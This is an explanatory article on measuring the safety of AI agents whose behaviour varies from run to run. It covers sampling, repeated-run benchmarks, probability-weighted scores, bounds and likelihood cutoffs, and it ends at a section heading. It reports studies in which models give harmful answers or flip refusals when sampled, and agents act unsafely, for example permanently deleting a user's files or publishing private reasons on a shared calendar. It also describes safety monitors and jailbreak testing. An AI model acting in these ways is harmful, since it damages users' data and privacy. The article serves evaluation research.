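# Probability-weighted safety scores for AI agents that act differently from run to run

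## Why one run of an agent does not settle whether it is safe

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several turns by calling tools, such as a file system or an email account, and reading the results. Most agents choose their words and actions partly at random, so the same agent can handle the same task safely on one run and unsafely on the next. A probability-weighted safety score grades such an agent from 0 to 1 by the share of its likely behaviour that is safe.

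*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the idea, and it starts with a criticism of current testing. Evaluators usually run an agent once or a few times on each task, have a judge (a program, another model or a person) label each run safe or unsafe, and report the percentage. That percentage describes what the agent did in those runs. How well it predicts what the agent will do next time depends on where the randomness comes from and how much there is.

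### Tokens, probabilities and decoding rules

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a separate decoding rule picks one token. The program appends that token to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

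Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. Three settings affect the draw: temperature, top-k and top-p. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, as the programming site Real Python explains. Values below 1 make the leading tokens more probable, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading token takes all the probability, which is why people write "temperature 0" for greedy decoding. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches p. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps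 A and B and excludes C. Some systems use both, often applying top-k first and then top-p to the remaining tokens, according to Modular's *Inference parameters*. The sampler rescales the probabilities of the tokens that are left so that they add up to 1.

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole sequence is a product:

P(t₁, t₂, t₃) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂)

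Suppose an agent has to free some disk space and writes a three-token command. The first token is "move" with probability 0.7 or "delete" with probability 0.3. After "delete", the second token is "old" (0.6) or "all" (0.4). After "delete all", the third is "files" (0.9) or "caches" (0.1). The command "delete all files" has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108, so an agent that samples its tokens issues it in about one run out of nine. Under greedy decoding, the agent always starts with "move" and never issues that command, so a tester would see nothing wrong.

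That number depends on the decoding rule as well as the model. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which lowers the chance of "delete all files" to about 0.047. With top-p at 0.7, the chance falls to zero because "move" alone reaches the 0.7 threshold. Greedy decoding can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the most probable first token were harmful, with a probability of 0.4, and two harmless tokens had 0.3 each, every greedy run would go wrong, but 60% of sampled runs would go well.

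### From tokens to an agent's actions

An agent runs this process in a loop, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes step by step. The model receives a context containing everything so far, then generates a response that may include reasoning, text and a tool call. The environment (the files, mailbox or website that the agent works on) returns a result, which is added to the context for the next step. A run is one execution of the agent from start to finish, and a trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs and environment responses in that run.

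Lin and colleagues count only the model's own tokens towards a trajectory's probability, and treat the environment's reply as fixed once the agent has made its call. The probability is still a product over many tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the trajectory gets longer. If every token had a probability of 0.95, a trajectory with 200 model tokens would have a probability of about 0.000035, or one in 28,500. So a sampling agent will hardly ever repeat any trajectory word for word, even the greedy one. This variation would be harmless if all the different wordings led to the same actions.

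Two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks, in twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 60,000 trajectories. With one model at temperature 1.0, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. A different word leads to a different tool call, the tool returns different text, and the agent's later steps build on that text. Bjarnason and colleagues measured whether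 the code worked, not whether the agent was safe, but nothing in this mechanism is particular to coding.

Both Django runs used temperature 0. Decoding at that setting is greedy and should give the same output every time, but floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Across the study, success rates varied from run to run at least as much at temperature 0 as at the temperatures the models' makers recommend.

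### What testers usually do

Agent-SafetyBench, a set of risky tasks for agents that Lin and colleagues use in their own experiments, originally came with one greedy run per task and one safe-or-unsafe label, called a single verdict here. Recent papers continue this practice. The main results of *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark in which models watch agent trajectories and decide when to interrupt, come from temperature 0. Other teams allow randomness but run each task only once, as in the main figures of *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026).

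There are decent reasons to test an agent with a single greedy run, since runs can be long and expensive and a greedy run is at least roughly repeatable. But according to Lin and colleagues, deployed agents "almost never run greedy", because sampling gives better results on the tasks themselves. The Llama 3.1 models in their experiments default to a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, and the Qwen2.5 models default to a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20. A greedy test of these models therefore examines a configuration that few users will encounter.

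Some current models do not let testers change the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who had requested a temperature of 0.1 posted the resulting error message, which said that the model supports only the default of 1. Each run of such a model is a random draw, so an agent that acts unsafely on a fifth of its runs at some task will show no unsafe behavior in a single run four times out of five, and in three runs in a row about half the time.

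### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single greedy run misses in plain question answering. The researchers used 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without the trick phrasing people use to get around a model's safety training. One question is how to write an email that fools people into giving up their bank details. Five models answered each question once under greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

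| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, that is a rise from one question to 56. The order of the models can also change with the number of samples per question. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B did when there were few samples, but to more questions past 1,000 samples.

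The right-hand column gives the share of questions that drew at least one answer judged harmful in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. Suppose a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer each time it was asked any of the questions. The chance of at least one harmful answer to a question in 10,000 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. That would put the model right next to Qwen2.5-7B in the table, although 99.99% of its answers would be harmless. The column counts a question that draws a harmful answer half the time the same as one that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. It also counts a question whose only "harmful" answer is a mistake by the judge, and even a very accurate judge will make a few mistakes over 10,000 answers.

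The comparison also changes both the number of answers and the temperature. Llama-3.1-8B normally runs at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cutoff that removes much of the low-probability tail, so 74.0% is probably too high for the model as most people use it.

The result still matters because rare harmful outputs add up at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output will produce one a day on average if it is asked a million questions a day. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmless for most of the 313 questions, but the model could also give harmful answers to most of them. Finding those answers by brute force takes a lot of compute, and most of the paper is about importance sampling, which takes less.

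### How often a refusal flips

The second experiment measures ordinary variation instead of rare events. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request twenty times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

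Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the twenty answers. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures. The range was 13% to 24% when only the seed changed at temperature 1.0, and 5% to 12% at temperature 0. Many flips involve partial answers, a vague middle category. When Larsen merged them with compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging them with refusal instead lowered it to 11.4%. The judge also adds noise. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature 0 occurred because the judge gave different labels to five answers that were exactly identical.

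Larsen then measured how often a single answer is wrong, treating the majority label as correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer drawn from the twenty matched the majority on 92.5% of requests, so a test that ran each request once would misclassify about one in thirteen. Taken separately, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

The label treated as correct depends on the temperature. At temperature 0 it is the majority of five greedy answers, so the 98.7% shows that one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers. It doesn't measure how well one answer predicts the behavior of an agent that samples. The majority label is also a lenient standard for safety. If a model refuses a request three times out of five and complies twice, its majority label is "refuse", and a single test that shows a refusal counts as correct.

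Both experiments tested small open-weight models on single questions. An agent makes a long series of choices and its tools return results along the way, so small differences have more chances to grow. But larger models with more safety training might vary less. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Several teams have repeated their benchmark runs, and the results mostly changed little. *PASTABench* ran seven open-weight models on all 1,139 trajectories eight times at temperature 0.7. Most of the reported rates had a standard deviation below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22 points. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), three runs of the same 60 attack cases gave a fairly stable total, and the number of successful attacks varied by at most one in 27 of 30 risk categories. Results varied more in the social-engineering benchmark, where three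 repeats of six model-scenario combinations gave standard deviations that averaged 7.1 points and reached 11.5, around a mean attack success rate of 27.2%. Results from its full set of 320 tasks per model should vary less than these small samples.

When a benchmark averages results over hundreds of tasks, those that change from success to failure between runs are largely offset by those that change the other way, so the averages can still be compared. This does not help a company that wants to know whether it can trust an agent with one particular job. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests twelve models on 73 tasks involving aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each task. In 268 of the 876 pairs of model and task, or 30.6%, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Two models, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash, had nearly equal success rates of 58.9%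 and 59.4%, but qwen3.7-max succeeded on all three runs for 50.7% of tasks, compared with 42.5% for gemini-3.5-flash. When a model left out a required step, it had often carried it out in another run of the same task.

The same thing happens with safety in frontier agents. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four of them 110 ordinary office requests, each with an opportunity to cause harm. In one, a manager wants a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to book it without publishing the reason on the company-wide calendar. Each agent made five attempts per task, and an attempt counted as safe if the agent finished the job harmlessly or stopped to ask. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%. These rates are a poor guide to safety in everyday office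 work, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that another strong model usually failed. The variation between attempts is more informative. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks, so on 42.7% of them it was safe on some attempts and unsafe on others. For those tasks, the verdict from a single attempt depends largely on chance, and the odds are unknown. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also safe at least once on more tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash (46.4%), although it was safe on all five attempts for fewer.

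So the ranking depends on the measure, and the measures depend on the number of runs. Going from five attempts to fifty can only lower the share of tasks that are safe every time and raise the share that are safe at least once, even if the agent stays the same. "At least one harmful answer in 10,000" also depends on the number of runs. Lin and colleagues want a quantity that depends only on the agent and its configuration, meaning the model, the decoding rule, the task prompt, the tools and the environment. They ask how much of what the agent is likely to do is safe.

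## Defining the score, from fully safe to fully unsafe

The safety score is the probability that the agent does something both likely and safe, divided by the probability that it does something likely. Lin and colleagues define it for one configuration at a time, and changing any part of that configuration, even just the temperature, can change the score.

Write r for a trajectory and P(r) for its probability under the configuration. J(r) is the judge's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. T is the likely set, which contains every trajectory whose probability reaches the likelihood cutoff. Where to put the cutoff is a problem of its own, so take T as given for now. The score is then

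S = (sum of P(r) over all r in T with J(r) = 0) ÷ (sum of P(r) over all r in T)

The sum in the denominator is the covered probability, M. The labels run in the opposite direction to the score, so a trajectory labelled 1 moves S towards 0.

S is the conditional probability that a run is safe, given that it is one of the likely runs. Lin and colleagues also describe it more loosely as "the probability the agent stays safe under the configuration", which drops the condition. How much this omission matters depends on M.

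### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of downloads. The agent has four likely trajectories, and the remaining 3% of the probability belongs to trajectories below the cutoff.

| What the agent does | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the files and moves the old ones to an archive | 0.55 | safe |
| Lists the files and asks the user which ones can go | 0.25 | safe |
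| Checks the disk space and permanently deletes all old files | 0.12 | unsafe |
| Checks the disk space and compresses the largest files | 0.05 | safe |
| Anything else | 0.03 | below the cutoff |

The probabilities of the safe trajectories in the likely set add up to 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.85, and those of the whole likely set add up to 0.97. So S = 0.85 ÷ 0.97 = 0.876. With a real agent, each row would split into many differently worded trajectories with tiny probabilities, but the arithmetic would be the same as long as those probabilities stayed above the cutoff.

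The most likely trajectory is safe, so a single greedy run would make this agent look safe. An unweighted count would give three safe trajectories out of four, or 0.75, regardless of how likely each one is. If the agent deleted the files with probability 0.55 and archived them with probability 0.12, the count would still be 0.75, but S would fall to 0.42 ÷ 0.97 = 0.433. The count also depends on wording. If the agent could phrase the deletion in two ways, each with probability 0.06, the count would drop to three out of five, although the agent would be no more dangerous and S would stay at 0.876.

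Lin and colleagues describe the score they report in their experiments as "the fraction of BOA-explored trajectories that the judger labels as safe" (BOA is their search program). Read literally, that is an unweighted fraction. The phrase is probably shorthand, since their definition and their rule for combining scores both use probabilities, but anyone reproducing their numbers would need to check whether the code weights trajectories by probability.

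### The same score as a tree

Trajectories that start the same way share a beginning, so they form a tree. Here is the file-tidying agent again, with the chance of taking each branch on the left and the score of each point on the right:

```
start                                     0.876
├── 0.80    lists the files               1
│   ├── 0.6875  archives the old ones     1 (safe)
│   └── 0.3125  asks the user             1 (safe)
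└── 0.20    checks the disk space         0.294
    ├── 0.60    deletes the old files     0 (unsafe)
    ├── 0.25    compresses large files    1 (safe)
    └── 0.15    anything else             below the cutoff
```

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that trajectory, for example 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for the deletion. A finished trajectory scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Every other point, or node, gets the probability-weighted mean of the scores of its children, the nodes directly below it. Calculating these means upwards from the ends of the branches gives S as the score at the top.

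The weights need some care where part of a branch lies below the cutoff. Let p(c) be the chance of moving from a node to its child c, and let m(c) be the chance that a run continuing from c ends up in the likely set. For a finished trajectory, m is 1 if it belongs to the likely set and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for any node v,

m(v) = sum over children of p(c) × m(c)

s(v) = (sum over children of p(c) × m(c) × s(c)) ÷ m(v)

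At the node where the agent has checked the disk space, m is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and the score is 0.25 ÷ 0.85 = 0.294. At the start, m is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97, which is the covered probability M, and the score is (0.80 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.294) ÷ 0.97 = 0.876. A simpler rule would rescale the remaining branches at each node without carrying m up to the parent node. The disk-space branch would then have its full weight of 0.20 instead of 0.17, giving a score of 0.859. The difference is small here, but it grows when the cutoff removes much more probability from some branches than from others.

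Lin and colleagues apply the weighted-mean rule both within a turn and across turns. The environment's reply is fixed, so its node has only one child and the same score as that child.

The scores inside the tree show where the risk lies. An agent that has listed the files is safe in every likely continuation, and one that has checked the disk space will probably delete something. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a closely related quantity to stop chatbot answers early. It is the probability that an answer, continued from its current point, will end up unsafe. For each partial answer in their training data, they generated 16 continuations, had a judge model label them and took the unsafe share. They then trained a separate model to predict that share from the chatbot's token probabilities over the first few steps. Their quantity has no cutoff. In the file-tidying example,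 it would be between 0.12 and 0.15 at the start and would jump to between 0.60 and 0.75 once the agent checked the disk space.

### From likely behavior to all behavior

These ranges come from a simple bound. Let Q be the overall chance that a run is safe, counting every trajectory and not just the likely ones. Safe runs inside the likely set contribute M × S to Q. Runs outside it have a total probability of 1 − M, and anywhere from none to all of them could be safe. Therefore

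M·S ≤ Q ≤ M·S + (1 − M)

For the file-tidying agent, Q lies between 0.85 and 0.88, and the unsafe probability lies between 0.12 and 0.15.

S always falls inside this interval. Quoting S as the agent's overall chance of being safe assumes that runs outside the likely set are safe exactly as often as those inside it, since only then does S equal Q. Lin and colleagues argue that safety training makes refusals typical and pushes unsafe behavior into the improbable tail. If they are right, runs outside the likely set are less safe than average, and S is higher than Q. The error can't be large when M is 0.97. But if another agent had the same score of 0.876 with a covered probability of only 0.40, its overall chance of a safe run could be anything from 0.35 to 0.95. The definition of Lin and colleagues returns only S, and readers can't tell these two agents apart without M.

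*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for models that generate text or other sequences. The method expands the tree of possible outputs, diverts every sufficiently improbable path into a separate end state, and keeps the original probabilities on the remaining paths. The true probability of a desired outcome is then at least the total probability of the remaining paths that achieve it, and at most that total plus all the diverted probability. In one test, a small model that plans manufacturing steps, trained on 15% of the data, got every test case right, yet more than 9% of its probability went to sequences that greedy decoding never picks.

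They also show how to tighten the upper bound by excluding diverted paths that have already broken a rule in a way no continuation can repair. Such paths are common with agents, because their actions are often irreversible. If 0.02 of the 0.03 probability below the cutoff came from runs in which the file-tidying agent had already permanently deleted the user's only copies, no later step could make those runs safe, and the upper bound would drop from 0.88 to 0.86.

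Dividing by M is optional. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) considered rescaling the probabilities of the tokens they kept, but decided against it so that their numbers would stay tied to the model's actual probabilities. Without the division, an agent whose likely trajectories are all safe but cover only 0.40 of its behavior would score 0.40, the same as an agent with full coverage that is unsafe on 60% of its runs. With the division, the first agent would score 1, the same as a perfectly safe agent with full coverage. Reporting both S and M distinguishes all three agents.

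Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, also do not divide their sum, but they add up the probability of harmful answers instead of safe ones. They gave four small models 100 harmful requests, and none of the models produced a harmful answer under greedy decoding. The harmful probability in the trees was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the highest was about 100 times the lowest. Branches left out of the trees could only add to these sums. However, the trees were only eight tokens deep, with at most two options at each step, so the judge was labelling the openings of answers. An opening that looked harmful would still count even if the answer turned into a refusal a sentence later.

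### What 1, 0 and 0.5 mean

A score of 1 means that the likely set contains no unsafe trajectory. Lin and colleagues call such an agent "robustly safe", but the term is too strong, because trajectories outside the likely set can still be unsafe. For example, a version of the file-tidying agent might never delete anything in its likely trajectories but do so in all of the 3% below the cutoff. It would score 1, yet if people used it a thousand times a day, it would delete files about 30 times a day. This is consistent with the bound, which puts the overall chance of a safe run between 0.97 and 1 when M = 0.97 and S = 1. An agent can also score 1 by refusing every task, because the formula doesn't measure whether the work gets done.

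At the other end, a score of 0 means that every likely trajectory is unsafe. Safe trajectories may still exist below the cutoff, with a total probability of up to 1 − M. If M is 0.97, at most 3% of runs are safe, and the agent is unfit for the task. If M is 0.40, up to 60% of runs could be safe, so a score of 0 is much less informative.

Scores between fully safe and fully unsafe are easiest to read as frequencies. With a score of 0.876, about one in eight of the likely runs is unsafe. The chance of at least one unsafe run grows with repeated use. If the agent runs once on each of five separate folders, the chance that every run is safe is between 0.85⁵ and 0.88⁵, or 44% to 53%.

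Very different patterns of risk can also produce the same score. Suppose one agent makes a single risky choice at the start, archiving or deleting with probability 0.5 each, and everything afterwards follows from that choice. Another agent takes 20 steps, with a 3.4% chance of doing something unsafe at each, so its chance of completing all 20 safely is 0.966²⁰, or about 0.5. If the cutoff leaves nothing out, both agents score about 0.5.

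The two agents need different fixes. Requiring the user's approval before any deletion would fix the agent with the single choice without changing the rest of its behavior. For the agent with 20 small risks, halving the risk at every step would raise the score only to about 0.71. Doubling the number of steps in the task leaves the first agent at 0.5, since it has already made its choice, but lowers the second to 0.25. The node scores show which pattern is present. In the tree of the agent with the single choice, the score goes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 in one step. In the other tree, it rises gradually with each safe step, reaching 0.71 after ten and 0.84 after fifteen.

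Both patterns are plausible for language models. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that replacing one token with a probable alternative can change the whole outcome of a text, even when the choice looks trivial, such as "woke" or "awoke" in the opening of a story. The two Django runs that split at "search" and "check" are an example in an agent. For the pattern of many small risks, the closest work in the literature is about task success, not safety. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, measured by the time a human would need. Success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. If unsafe actions followed the same law, the agent with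 20 small risks would score 0.8 on a task of six or seven steps.

The evidence for a constant rate has since weakened. Later analyses, which *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reviews, fitted curves in which the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, and Ord himself now thinks this is probably right. But these curves come from comparing tasks of different lengths, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that this can't distinguish a risk that declines during a task from differences in risk between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half have none. Across all runs still going, the risk per step starts at 5% and falls to about 1% after 20 steps because most of the risky runs have already failed, even though no task has become safer. Measuring how risk changes within a task requires running that task repeatedly and recording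 where each failed run went wrong.

### Whether any unsafe output is likely enough

The score grew out of a simpler question about single answers to a prompt, without tools or further turns. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) asked whether any answer that the judge labels harmful has a probability that reaches the cutoff. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem, a jailbreak being a harmful answer that gets past the model's safety training. Anyone can check a "yes" because it comes with the harmful answer, but the reliability of a "no" depends on how good the search was, because there are far too many possible answers to examine them all.

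Once the question covers whole trajectories, with the same judge and the same cutoff, the answer is "yes" exactly when S is below 1. To see this, rewrite the definition as

S = 1 − (total probability of the unsafe trajectories in T) ÷ M

Every trajectory in T has reached the cutoff, so its probability is above zero. A single unsafe trajectory in T therefore makes the fraction positive and S less than 1. If T contains no unsafe trajectory, the fraction is zero and S is 1.

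For the file-tidying agent, the answer is "yes" because of the deletion. It would still be "yes" if the deletion had a probability of 0.0001, as long as that was above the cutoff, but S would then be very close to 1. The score therefore gives the yes-or-no answer and also measures how much of the likely behavior is unsafe. This makes it harder to compute, because a search for a "yes" can stop at the first unsafe trajectory, whereas an exact value of S requires the label and probability of every trajectory in the likely set.

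### Earlier forms of the idea

Decades ago, computer scientists made the same change from a yes-or-no question to a probability in formal verification, which uses mathematical models to prove how systems behave. Teaching slides for PRISM, a program for checking models that involve chance, contrast the requirement that a system can never reach a failure with the requirement that it reaches one with a probability below 0.1. To test the second kind of requirement, a checker adds up the probabilities of all paths from the initial state to a failure. *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019) calls these "danger paths". The file-tidying agent has one danger path in its likely set, with a probability of 0.12. Dividing that by M gives 1 − S.

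Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) apply this method to agents in a monitoring system called *ProbGuard*, which is unrelated to Huang and colleagues' system of the same name. They reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, they count how often one situation leads to another. When the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen, the stove was on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases. The monitor uses these frequencies to compute the chance that the robot will never reach an unsafe situation from its current one, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a set threshold. In household tasks, intervening by prompting the agent again cut unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. This approach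 doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it treats all histories that lead to the same few facts as the same, unlike the tree of trajectories, which has a separate node for each history.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) replaces the usual verdict of "verified" or "not verified" with the probability that a neural network violates a given requirement. The randomness in that measure comes from drawing the inputs, whereas in the safety score the input is fixed and the randomness comes from the model's own sampling.

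Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language model outputs. They sampled many answers to the same prompt and computed an upper limit, at a confidence level chosen in advance, on the probability that the next answer would be bad. If none of 1,024 answers is bad, for example, the probability of a bad answer is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. They tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. The limit is also high when there are few samples, so the true chance may have been lower. In a separate test with harmful requests, the sampled answers of three models were on average more toxic than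 their greedy answers.

Scholten and colleagues bound the unsafe probability itself, over everything the model might write in reply to a given prompt. A search through the tree needs a likelihood cutoff because there are too many improbable trajectories to visit them all, but sampling doesn't, since improbable answers turn up less often.

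## Deciding which trajectories are likely enough to count

The safety score counts only trajectories whose probability reaches the likelihood cutoff, so the score depends on where the evaluator sets that cutoff. A fixed cutoff, such as one in a million, doesn't work because a trajectory becomes less probable with every token the agent writes, whatever the agent is doing.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how quickly this happens. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of options a model has at each token. A factor of 2 means that the next token is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Six Llama-based models answered science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, and their branching factors ranged from 1.23 to 1.35. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which uses these settings by default, had a factor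 of 1.31.

At that rate, a typical output of n tokens has a probability of about 1 ÷ 1.31ⁿ, which is 1.4 in a million for 50 tokens and 0.09 in a million for 60. A cutoff of one in a million would keep a typical 50-token output but drop a typical 60-token one. At 300 tokens, the typical probability is below 10⁻³⁵, and a cutoff low enough to keep such an output would also keep almost any short one, however strange.

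### A cutoff that depends on length

Lin and colleagues lower the cutoff as trajectories get longer. For a trajectory with n model tokens, the cutoff is

τ(n) = ε × L_n

L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled trajectory, counting only trajectories at least n tokens long. The evaluator chooses ε, a number between 0 and 1 that is usually very small. Lin and colleagues explain that the rule requires a trajectory to be at least ε times as likely as "a typical n-token prefix".

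But L_n is usually much larger than the probability of a typical prefix. Suppose for simplicity that every trajectory reaches n tokens. A sequence x comes up with probability P(x), and when it does, it adds the value P(x) to the average. So

L_n = sum of P(x)² over all sequences x of n tokens

Squaring the probabilities gives the most likely sequences disproportionate weight. If an agent writes one sequence half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 500 others, each of the others has a probability of 0.001. L_n is then 0.5² + 500 × 0.001² = 0.2505. Half of all runs produce a sequence about 250 times less likely than L_n, although L_n is meant to be a typical value.

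The general reason is Jensen's inequality, which implies that the mean of a set of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean:

L_n = E[P] ≥ exp(E[ln P])

E is the average over sampled trajectories. The two sides are equal only if all possible sequences are equally likely. For long outputs, the geometric mean on the right better reflects a typical run, because summing many token-level logarithms tends to even out the extremes.

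*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails is about a hundred billion times less likely, but there are so many sequences with roughly 70 heads that nearly all real results are of this kind. As *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains, the most probable sequences hold a share of the total probability that shrinks toward zero as length grows. A set of likely trajectories built from the most probable ones can therefore leave out most of what an agent does.

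### Fifty tokens, worked through

The effect can be calculated exactly for a hypothetical agent that always writes 50 tokens. Each token is the main choice with probability 0.9 or one of ten alternatives with probability 0.01 each, regardless of what came before.

The squared probabilities for one token add up to 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811, so L₅₀ = 0.811⁵⁰, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. The trajectory that takes the main choice every time accounts for 94% of that sum, although the agent produces it in only one run out of 194. With ε = 0.0001, the cutoff is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. Each alternative makes a trajectory 90 times less likely:

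| Alternatives in the trajectory | Probability of each such trajectory | Share of all runs | In the likely set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.5% | yes |
| 1 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | yes |
| 2 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8% | yes |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 13.9% | yes |
| 4 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 18.1% | no |
| 5 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 18.5% | no |
| 6 or more | at most 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 38.4% | no |

Only trajectories with at most three alternatives are in the likely set, and together they make up about 25% of the probability. The average run contains five alternatives, so its probability is well below the cutoff. If every trajectory in the likely set were safe, this agent would score 1 even though the other 75% of its behavior had not been examined.

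The share also depends on length, although the rule is meant to correct for it. The next table compares this agent, whose branching factor is 1.74, with a more predictable one, with ε still at 0.0001. The second agent makes the main choice with probability 0.96 and each of ten alternatives with probability 0.004. Its branching factor is 1.30, which is within the range that Yang and colleagues measured.

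| Tokens | Covered probability, branching factor 1.74 | Covered probability, branching factor 1.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 94% |
| 50 | 25% | 68% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 23% |
| 200 | 0.015% | 4.0% |

Both L_n and the probability of a typical trajectory shrink exponentially, but L_n shrinks more slowly, so the gap between them widens with every token. Lin and colleagues note that a single agent turn often takes hundreds of tokens. Real models don't choose each token independently with the same odds, so these percentages are not forecasts for any particular agent. But they show that two agents tested with the same ε can have very different covered probabilities, and that the one with more varied wording will usually have less of its behavior examined.

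In practice, evaluators can't add up the squared probabilities of all possible sequences, so they have to estimate L_n by sampling trajectories and averaging their probabilities. That average depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the few very likely sequences. Even with ε fixed, estimating L₅₀ for the first agent from 50 runs would produce a likely set that covers 11% of the probability about 23% of the time, 25% about 59% of the time and 43% about 18% of the time.

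### Why ε is not a failure rate

It is wrong to read ε = 0.0001 as "one run in 10,000", as Lin and colleagues did in earlier work on single answers. Their finding that a lower ε exposed more unsafe outputs still makes sense, because lowering ε can only add trajectories to the likely set.

ε is a ratio between the probability of one exact sequence of tokens and L_n. For the invented agent with 50 tokens, a trajectory right at the cutoff would come up about once in 350 million runs. At the same time, unsafe behavior could occur in up to 75% of runs without a single unsafe trajectory reaching the cutoff. A score of 1 at ε = 0.0001 therefore doesn't imply that fewer than one run in 10,000 is unsafe.

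### One action in many wordings

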